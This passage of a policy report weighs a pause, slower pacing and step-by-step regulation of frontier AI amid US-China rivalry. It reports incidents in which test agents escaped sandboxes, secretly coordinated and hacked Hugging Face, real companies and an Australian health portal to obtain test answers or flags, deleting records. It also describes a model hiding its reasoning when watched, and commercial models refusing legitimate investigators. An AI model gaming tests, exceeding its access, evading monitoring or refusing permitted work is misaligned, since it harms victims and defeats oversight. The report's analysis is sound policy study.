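# Governing fast-advancing AI among rival powers: a pause, a slower pace or step-by-step rules

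## The rival powers, the technology and the choices open to regulators

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are close behind. The two governments distrust each other, and both see AI as a source of economic and military strength. Both also worry about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons developed with AI, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, the Brazilian news magazine Veja's account of the two presidents' meeting in November 2026.

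This rivalry makes the technology harder to regulate. A government that restrains its own companies fears that the other side will carry on, and no higher authority can make both stop at the same time. Governments elsewhere have a different problem, because the models used in their countries and some of the accidents that affect them come from abroad.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

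A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the program that runs them. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word (a token) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The grader is a weak point because the model can learn to score well in ways its developers never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is relevant to the incidents described below.

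Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb for a standard model is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its maker takes on extra duties. Doubling the training text would push the example model over that threshold. A run of this size occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Many proposals for limits therefore start from chips and data centres, which are easier to count than ideas.

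Inference is the running of a trained model. A single answer takes little compute, roughly two operations per parameter for each token, but the same weights solve harder problems when the model first produces a long chain of reasoning or when many copies work at once. Developers also turn models into agents by giving them tools such as a web browser and a command line, setting them a goal and letting them work for hours. A limit on training compute does not directly restrict any of these methods.

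The developer then has to decide whether to publish the weights. If it keeps them and sells access, it can watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. Anyone with enough hardware can run and modify a model whose weights are published, called an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Laboratories already do this in part by using their own models to write code and run experiments. In its full form, no human would take part. Researchers disagree about when that might happen and how much it would speed up AI development. If it does happen, rules could go out of date faster than legislators can revise them, and a lead of a few months might widen until a rival cannot close it.

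### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, much of the argument about AI agents escaping control relied on forecasts and laboratory demonstrations, but developers then began to disclose real cases.

The largest incident began inside OpenAI, which was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models had weaker safeguards than a released product and were supposed to work in sandboxes, virtual computers sealed off from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left one another notes on an internal software server, found a way onto the internet and, from 10 July, used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to a Reuters count relayed by VOA, the US government's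 international broadcaster.

The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed, so the break-in did not improve their scores. They kept going because a public description of the test suggested a stricter grader than the one OpenAI was using.

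The agents did limited damage. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and credentials, and copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It reported the attack to law enforcement and then disclosed it publicly on 16 July, still not knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Its staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company identified itself the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI could have known sooner. One of its teams had seen agents using the message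 board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related server failure in early July did not grasp what that meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signals.

Open-weight models can help defenders as well as attackers. After American agents attacked Hugging Face, its investigators needed an AI model to sort through more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. The commercial models they tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines. No one could have withdrawn the model from them, and an attacker would benefit equally from that.

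OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs and describes three break-ins at real organisations, the earliest in April. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in breaking into a mock target to retrieve hidden text. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

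The model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. A second model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public Python package registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, including one belonging to a security firm whose credentials the model then used. A third, unreleased model scanned some 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after its reasoning identified the target as real. Anthropic's staff began the search on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and notified the victims on 27 July. The two organisations they initially reached had not noticed the attacks.

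Anthropic initially judged these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but later changed its mind. In a follow-up assessment, it added a fourth incident, from January, reported that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records, and attributed the behaviour to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The main evidence came from replaying the Mythos 5 run with altered clues. The model still took offensive actions when the researchers made it plainer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results apply to real systems, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

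The change of diagnosis matters for policy. If the cause is an open network connection, stricter standards for test environments would fix the problem, and Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But its researchers could not find a single root cause in training for the biased reasoning, and nobody can say how long that kind of research will take. Anthropic gives this as one reason it wants AI development to slow down.

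In the last case, which crossed a border, an internal OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching medical spending early on 19 June, Australian time, and had first failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. In the Medicare portal, it read internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that this may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

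OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach angered the Australian government, whose own systems had detected nothing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company wrote to the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and sent the message to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Government staff first saw it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days.

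All of these agents were internal or being tested, and they ran without the safeguards of a public product. A rule that applies only after a company releases a model would have come too late for all of them.

### What each power has and wants

The United States has the strongest AI developers, and its government wants to keep that lead. President Donald Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he described AI as almost entirely positive, with some negative aspects that call for care, and rejected any global regulation that would stifle it. His administration objects most to measures that would slow development, especially those that other countries help control, but it accepts some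 precautions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, even as they compete for supremacy.

China is close behind the United States, near enough to believe it can catch up, according to Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA. That belief explains much of Beijing's behaviour. On the day Trump spoke in Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for closer coordination to keep AI always under human control. His request is consistent with sincere worry, but also with China's interest as the follower, since an agreed limit would constrain whoever reached it first. In September the two governments had agreed to create a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. This was a modest step compared with what Xi asked for, and its details were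 still unsettled when the presidents met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies also publish many of their strongest models as open weights, which wins them users abroad but is in tension with Xi's wish for control.

The European Union builds few frontier models, but it has a market of some 450 million people and a law, the AI Act of 2024, that imposes duties on any company offering models there, wherever the company is based. This gives the EU leverage as long as developers would rather comply than stay away. European businesses that depend on American or Chinese models have reason to fear that developers will stay away, and industry groups have lobbied to postpone parts of the Act.

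Countries that mainly buy AI have less to bargain with. After the Medicare breach, Australia set up a taskforce and asked whether anyone had committed an offence, but could not say at first whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident clearly showed the need for Australian AI standards, which may require companies to report when their agents hack someone by mistake. A dedicated AI safety law could follow in 2027. Countries in this position urgently need to hear about accidents promptly, and neither American leadership nor a Chinese open-weight model provides that.

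Each of these powers contains groups with different interests. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable slowing of frontier development, though its president opposes brakes, and OpenAI accepts slowing "when needed". Both companies compete for customers, so each has an interest in rules that bind its rivals as tightly as itself. American chipmakers lose sales whenever Washington tightens its export controls on advanced chips. The public's interests differ too. Australian officials worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready to, and Australians learned of it about 14 weeks after it happened. The correspondence became public only because a senator asked for it.

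### Five options

Proposals for governing frontier AI under these conditions fall into five groups.

- Stopping by agreement means that the governments with frontier developers on their soil jointly halt, for a fixed or open-ended time, the training of models beyond a set limit.
- Slowing down means that developers or governments deliberately hold back the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while training continues.
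- Regulating step by step means adding duties such as testing, outside audits and incident reporting, and tightening them over time as development goes on.
- Staying ahead means that one country, in practice the United States, protects its lead by building quickly and denying rivals the best chips, in the belief that whoever leads will have most say over safety.
- Limited cooperation means that rivals go on competing but agree on a few narrow matters where both stand to lose, such as warning each other of a dangerous incident.

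A government can hold several of these positions at once. Washington pursues the fourth and has accepted a little of the fifth.

People often confuse the first two options, usually called a "pause" and "pacing". If developers bring out a markedly stronger generation of models every six months, a pause sets a ceiling, and nobody trains a model above it until the parties lift it. Pacing would still let each new generation arrive, but might stretch the interval to twelve months. Company announcements add to the confusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company "paused" external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after its incidents, which stopped some testing but no training. OpenAI delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs after the attack on Hugging Face, which is closer to pacing, though only one company did it, and only briefly.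 Inspectors policing a pause need only look for training runs above the ceiling, whereas pacing requires the parties to agree first on how to measure capability.

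## The case for stopping frontier training by agreement

People who want governments to set such a ceiling argue that nobody yet knows how to keep AI models safe once they are much more capable than today's, and that a failure with such a model might be impossible to undo. They also argue that any company or country would lose too much by stopping while its rivals carry on, so governments have to stop everyone together and keep training stopped until safety research catches up. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some people accept most of them without wanting a stop.

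### The argument and its weak points

The claim about safety has the most evidence behind it. Developers check a new model mainly by watching its behavior in tests and reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how both methods have started to fail with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. About half the time, Astra could tell it was in a test. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Anthropic's failure to find a root cause for its own models' break-ins also supports the claim.

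Unreliable tests do not prove that the models are dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that he believes AI can be built safely, and that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. But Anthropic would probably have to rely on such unreliable tests to learn of the danger.

There is much less evidence about whether harm from AI would be irreversible. People could repair most of what AI agents broke in 2026. The worry is that later models could copy themselves to other computers, hide from their owners and resist a shutdown. Engineers made aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, but that method won't work for AI if nobody recovers from the first serious accident. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes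 among the risks human extinction caused by a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend), geopolitical instability and misuse. No incident so far can confirm or rule out extinction, so the case for an agreement depends heavily on how likely extinction has to be before a stop makes sense.

Supporters of a ban disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, makes the weaker claim that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that people should not play such games. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Cerón Uribe's claim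 is easier to defend because it requires only a serious chance of disaster. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, denies even that, calling the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded.

Companies have strong reasons not to stop alone. Each week that one holds back, a rival can release a better model and take its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI allowed for this pressure in its safety framework in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. OpenAI did later halt its biggest training run because of Astra's hacking ability, but only for a few weeks.

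Countries face a similar problem. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two countries gain if both hold back, but one that holds back alone is exposed.

Even if all of this is right, it only supports joint restraint of some kind. The case for a complete stop also assumes that safety research cannot catch up while training continues at a slower pace. Amodei wants to slow down but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. Senator Bernie Sanders replies that a driver heading for a cliff should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how close the danger is, and the people who build the models disagree about that.

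### Five proposals for a stop

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. They asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

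The draft treaty followed in November 2025, written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American law, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In early October more than two dozen researchers, including the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause".

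| Proposal | What it would forbid | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refused | The end of the period |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Open-ended | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
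| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Training above a compute cap, and dangerous AI research | Open-ended | A coalition led by the United States and China | Confidence that development can go on without catastrophic risk |
| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence and, for the time being, advanced AI development | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for the rest | A new US federal agency | For the temporary part, working rules and a review process |
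| Hardwired pause, 2026 | Frontier training and the production of chips that can do it | About ten years | The United States, China and the countries that supply chipmaking equipment | The end of the period, or a breakdown if cheating becomes too easy |

No major laboratory stopped frontier training in 2023. Nothing compelled them to, and the proposed limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was hard to define, since one model can be better at mathematics and worse at writing. MIRI's researchers chose to limit training compute, which inspectors can measure. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare any run above 10^22 FLOP and get it approved (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). By the rule of thumb that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, a model with 30 billion parameters trained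 on 5 trillion tokens of text would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap.

This ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, low enough to stop companies from repeating training runs they have already done, as well as from going further. One reason to set it so low comes from arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment so that, if Iran broke the deal, it would still need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. *AI breakout time* applies the same idea to a pause. The higher the ceiling, the closer everyone already is to dangerous capabilities, and the less time other countries have to react when someone cheats.

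*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how a regime based on the MIRI draft would work. Owners would move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. Devices in the hardware would check for prohibited training and guard against tampering. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to make sure they went only to monitored data centres.

The same regime restricts research. Some researchers are looking for ways to train one model across many distant sites, which would let a cheater avoid the large data centres that inspectors watch. Others make training more efficient, so that a run below the cap produces a stronger model each year. Without research limits, a compute cap would therefore become less effective over time. But research is also the hardest item on the list to police, because it doesn't require large facilities that inspectors can easily find.

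The Sanders-Casar bill has a different weakness: it defines superintelligence too broadly. The official summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this could include models already on sale, which match many professionals at writing software and answering scientific questions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors described something narrower to reporters, an AI that exceeds humans across most domains or one able to destroy or disempower humanity. The difference matters because the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found, and individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty",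 which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

The bill would also stop American companies before China had agreed to anything. It tells the US government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad, but those would take time. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that nobody can risk stopping alone. In partial defence, Holliday argues that the United States could pause by itself for a while and that this might get China interested.

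A domestic stop can also be temporary. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests one that would last only until the government had rules for resuming training. Companies would have to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers, leaving none to build the next model. The measure is simple, and the paper rates it the easiest of its four options to carry out.

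### How the hardwired pause would work

The hardwired pause is the most developed attempt to keep AI in use while stopping its development. Fithian and Holliday explained it in an interview with the science magazine *Nautilus*. They also wrote about it in *Mint* with the economist Barry Eichengreen, another member of the group, in an article titled *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They assume that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. The two countries do not have to trust each other beyond that.

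First, the governments would halt production of chips that can train frontier models. A handful of governments could do this because so few companies can supply the chip industry. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the mirrors in those machines come from a single German company, Zeiss. China has tried hardest to build its own supply chain and can make the second-best type of machine, but it still needs foreign components. Fithian concedes that imposing a halt on an unwilling superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

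Chip factories would then switch to inference-only chips, which can run an existing model but are impractical for training a new one. Such chips are possible because training needs operations that inference doesn't. Inference passes data through the model in one direction, from the question to the next token of the answer. Training must also work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then update the weights. The strictest design etches the weights of one approved model into the chip's circuits, where nobody can change them. Companies already make chips with etched weights, but they sell poorly because a better model soon comes along, a drawback that a pause would remove.

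The chips already sold are a bigger problem, since they can train models and changes at the factory can't remove that ability. Under the plan, governments would find and register nearly all of them. Fithian expects this to be feasible because AI chips are expensive business equipment. They leave sales records and tax filings, and a company that hides them from the tax authorities loses a valuable deduction. While the registered chips remained in service, inspectors would check that they were running models and not training them. As inference-only chips became available, owners would phase the old ones out. Some training-capable chips could remain in "scientific preserves", which are internationally governed sites for declared and transparent research.

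Chip wear would help, though perhaps less than it first seems. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years. An unnamed Google architect quoted there expects one to two years under normal load, and three at most. At that rate, nearly all of today's working chips would fail well before a ten-year pause ended. But part of the estimate reflects obsolescence, because owners replace working chips when faster ones come out, and a halt in production would give them a reason to keep old chips running. Someone planning to cheat could also store chips unused, so governments would still need the register.

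The inference-only chips that would replace existing ones may not be ready on time either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as moderately feasible and one to four years away. Some chips now sold for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could probably do training without much extra effort. New chips would have to be designed to perform poorly at training, and rivals would work hard to get around the restriction. Until these chips exist in large numbers, the pause depends on monitoring the old ones with tools that Fithian says are still in development.

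The more drastic option is to stop making AI chips altogether. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that this would need only fairly light monitoring of a few key suppliers. A ban on production would be easier to police because any new AI chip would break the rules, so nobody would have to examine what it could do. But the world could not expand its use of existing models, and its capacity to run them would shrink as chips wore out.

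The ten-year figure is an estimate. In Mint, Fithian and his co-authors say that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Fithian says that training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips four to six months, or at least 400,000 to 600,000 chip-months. A cheater with 10,000 hidden chips would need at least 40 to 60 months to repeat it, assuming the work divides neatly among them. If, for illustration, better methods halved the computation required each year, then after three years the same chips could do the job in 5 to 7.5 months.

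The hardwired pause would also leave existing models in place. Today's agents could keep breaking into systems they should not touch, and users could still get more out of them without further training. *The Closing Window* would allow inference on the grounds that current systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers built a system that was catastrophically dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor its use as well, including on small clusters. Astra's hacking ability makes this a near-term concern. Holliday says that inference-only chips could be set up to run only models that have passed safety standards, which would solve part of the problem but create another, discussed below.

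### What happens when the pause ends

The best-known technical objection to a pause is that it creates an overhang, a stock of chips and ideas that developers use all at once when training resumes. Capabilities would then jump instead of rising in steps that people could study. A reader of the blog AI Impacts gives a reason to take this objection more seriously for AI than for other technologies. In many fields, the main bottleneck is research on the technology itself, so little accumulates during a pause. AI progress may instead be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

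The size of the jump depends on what the agreement stops. Suppose the total capacity of the world's training chips doubles every year, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year. If governments forbid training but both trends continue, a developer could start a run after five years that was 2^5 × 2^5 = 1,024 times as effective as the last one before the pause. Halting the production of training chips as well would remove the growth in capacity and leave a factor of 2^5 = 32 from better methods. After ten years, the factor would be about a million if chip production continued and about a thousand if it stopped. Research limits like those in the MIRI draft would reduce the gain from better methods.

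This is a good argument for stopping chips as well as training runs. *We need a hardware moratorium now* goes further and calls a halt to hardware the only intervention that can work. One of its reasons is that open-weight developers, who are some way behind the frontier, need chips too. Another is that stopping gets harder as companies invest more, so a moratorium that is difficult today may be politically impossible within a few years.

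Hardware limits would only partly remove the overhang. Under the hardwired pause, factories would keep making inference-only chips and could return to training-capable ones when the pause ended. Rebuilding the supply of those chips would take time, which governments could use to raise the ceiling in steps. They would have to agree on the steps beforehand, because every developer would want to get ahead as soon as the pause ended.

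An overhang also makes a pause less stable while it is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* tests this on Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, halt frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both sides obey the rules, but their stock of computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly resumed training would therefore get ahead of the frozen frontier faster in 2039 than in 2035, even if the two countries' models had stayed equal. The agreement holds only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance, and that time shrinks every year. Plan A's inspectors count chips and audit data centres, but they do not stop the total from rising. The hardwired pause does better here because the supply of training-capable chips would fall.

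### Permanence and power

Some critics worry that a temporary stop would never end. This is partly the intention of the Sanders-Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause other advanced development until the new agency had rules and a review process, which an agency that is slow, underfunded or hostile to AI could delay for years. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the stop would end only with scientific consensus, which a determined minority of experts could block. MIRI's draft has a similar problem because someone has to decide when development is safe, and no test can yet settle that.

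A fixed term is the obvious remedy, and the hardwired pause has one, but it might end before safety research is ready. Governments would then have to renew the agreement, and each country would reconsider whether it gained more by staying or leaving. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday are fairly hopeful about this. They describe the pause as a repeated game, in which a country that cheats for a quick gain loses the benefits of future cooperation. This reasoning is sound if the gain is modest, but much weaker if a few months of secret training could produce a decisive advantage, because the winner might not care about future cooperation. As training becomes more efficient, a stop also becomes harder to police each year, which makes it more likely to collapse than to last for ever.

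The concern about power is harder to answer. An effective regime would need to track every large group of AI chips, enter the buildings that held them, and forbid some kinds of research. *How to pace the US frontier* warns that a government might use its control over AI badly, through malice or incompetence. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether even slowing AI down would do more good than harm, largely because governments may regulate badly. They would rule out any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

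A pause could well protect the companies that own today's best models from new competitors, since nobody could train a better one. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday admit that these developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, already suspects Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking rules they can shape to keep others out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

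Designers can limit these powers to some extent. A rule that covers only large clusters would not affect ordinary computers, and price regulation or compulsory licensing could restrain the monopolists. Restricting chips to approved models deserves particular suspicion because whoever kept the list would decide which AI models billions of people could use. A pause on training does not require this restriction, since chips that cannot train are enough. Supporters of a pause can also reply that racing concentrates power too, in whichever company or government wins. This is fair, but the winner of a race and the head of a global inspectorate would both hold alarming power, and it is unclear which would be easier to remove.

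### Political support

Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan, and the record so far supports him. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar's bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Trump, who could veto it, told the United Nations General Assembly the day before they unveiled it that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Investors also disliked the idea. When AI executives called for a slowdown that month, Nvidia's shares fell 3% in a day and Intel's 6%. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, however, expected no material slowdown in AI companies' growth because existing models could go on serving customers. He was discussing a pause in developing new models, and a pause that also stopped production of Nvidia's main chips would hit the chipmakers much harder.

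Holliday and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* both say that moods might change as AI starts to disrupt more of ordinary life. That essay is fairly pessimistic about regulation inside one country, and more so about agreements between countries.

A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans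 said "too fast".

These answers do not amount to support for a pause, because a person who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a complete stop, a slower pace, stricter testing or help for people who lose their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the AP, worries most about self-driving trucks. A halt to frontier training might do little for him, because companies could keep deploying existing systems. People answering a general question about speed also do not learn what they would have to give up under a stop, or say whether they would still want one if China refused.

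An older poll came closer. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 63% of voters said that regulation should actively aim to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. That is a clear majority for the goal of a ban, but the poll is three years old, and supporting that goal does not commit a voter to stopping all frontier training for ten years or letting foreign inspectors into American data centres.

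## The case for slowing down without stopping

In 2026 the idea of slowing AI down spread from AI companies' critics to the companies themselves. In June Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing development, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, though Scientific American said it lacked specifics. In late July, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that once AI models do AI research, development might speed up until nobody can understand or control the results.

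The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* when it had 1,224 signatures, and the total later passed 1,300. He admired the wording because people who disagreed about how soon a slowdown might be necessary could all sign. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, though this committed them to very little at that stage.

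The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tested the letter's reasoning in an August report. It found decent evidence that companies were getting closer to automating AI research, but much less evidence of how far this would speed up progress. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a faster trend, while an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent change. Newer evidence favours the letter. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

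Fist and Khan complain in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that "pacing" is a vague word. They would define it as an if-then rule. Governments would first work out which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would get incentives to move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely or into safety work, such as using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. Under this rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Amodei goes further and wants AI to improve more slowly than it does now.

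### Amodei's three steps

Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach safety researchers much. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gives two reasons why he changed his mind. The first is that AI had begun to advance drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which showed him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

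His first step is to put evaluators inside every frontier company. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to The Indian Express. They would check how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and report incidents. This might have helped at OpenAI, whose staff missed the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. An outsider reading the same records would have had less reason to drop the matter.

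Amodei's model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one.

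Anthropic committed to this step immediately, OpenAI followed, and METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic. METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress came from internal data and staff interviews, so the public has already learned something from the arrangement that it could not have learned otherwise. But METR cannot make Anthropic do anything. Mowshowitz adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies need to protect trade secrets. A law could give evaluators the authority they lack, but it would not fix the pay gap unless it also set their salaries or restricted their moves into the industry.

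The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A pact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models would look a lot like such an agreement. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

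Companies that agree to slow down for safety reasons might still violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Sharing test methods or incident reports carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates or a ceiling on capabilities, but it also does less to slow anyone down. A company can delay a model on its own without this risk. Congress can also order every company to do so, or it can exempt an agreement from antitrust law.

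Amodei's third step is coordination with China, beginning with narrow agreements and perhaps leading to a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

### Five principles for a law

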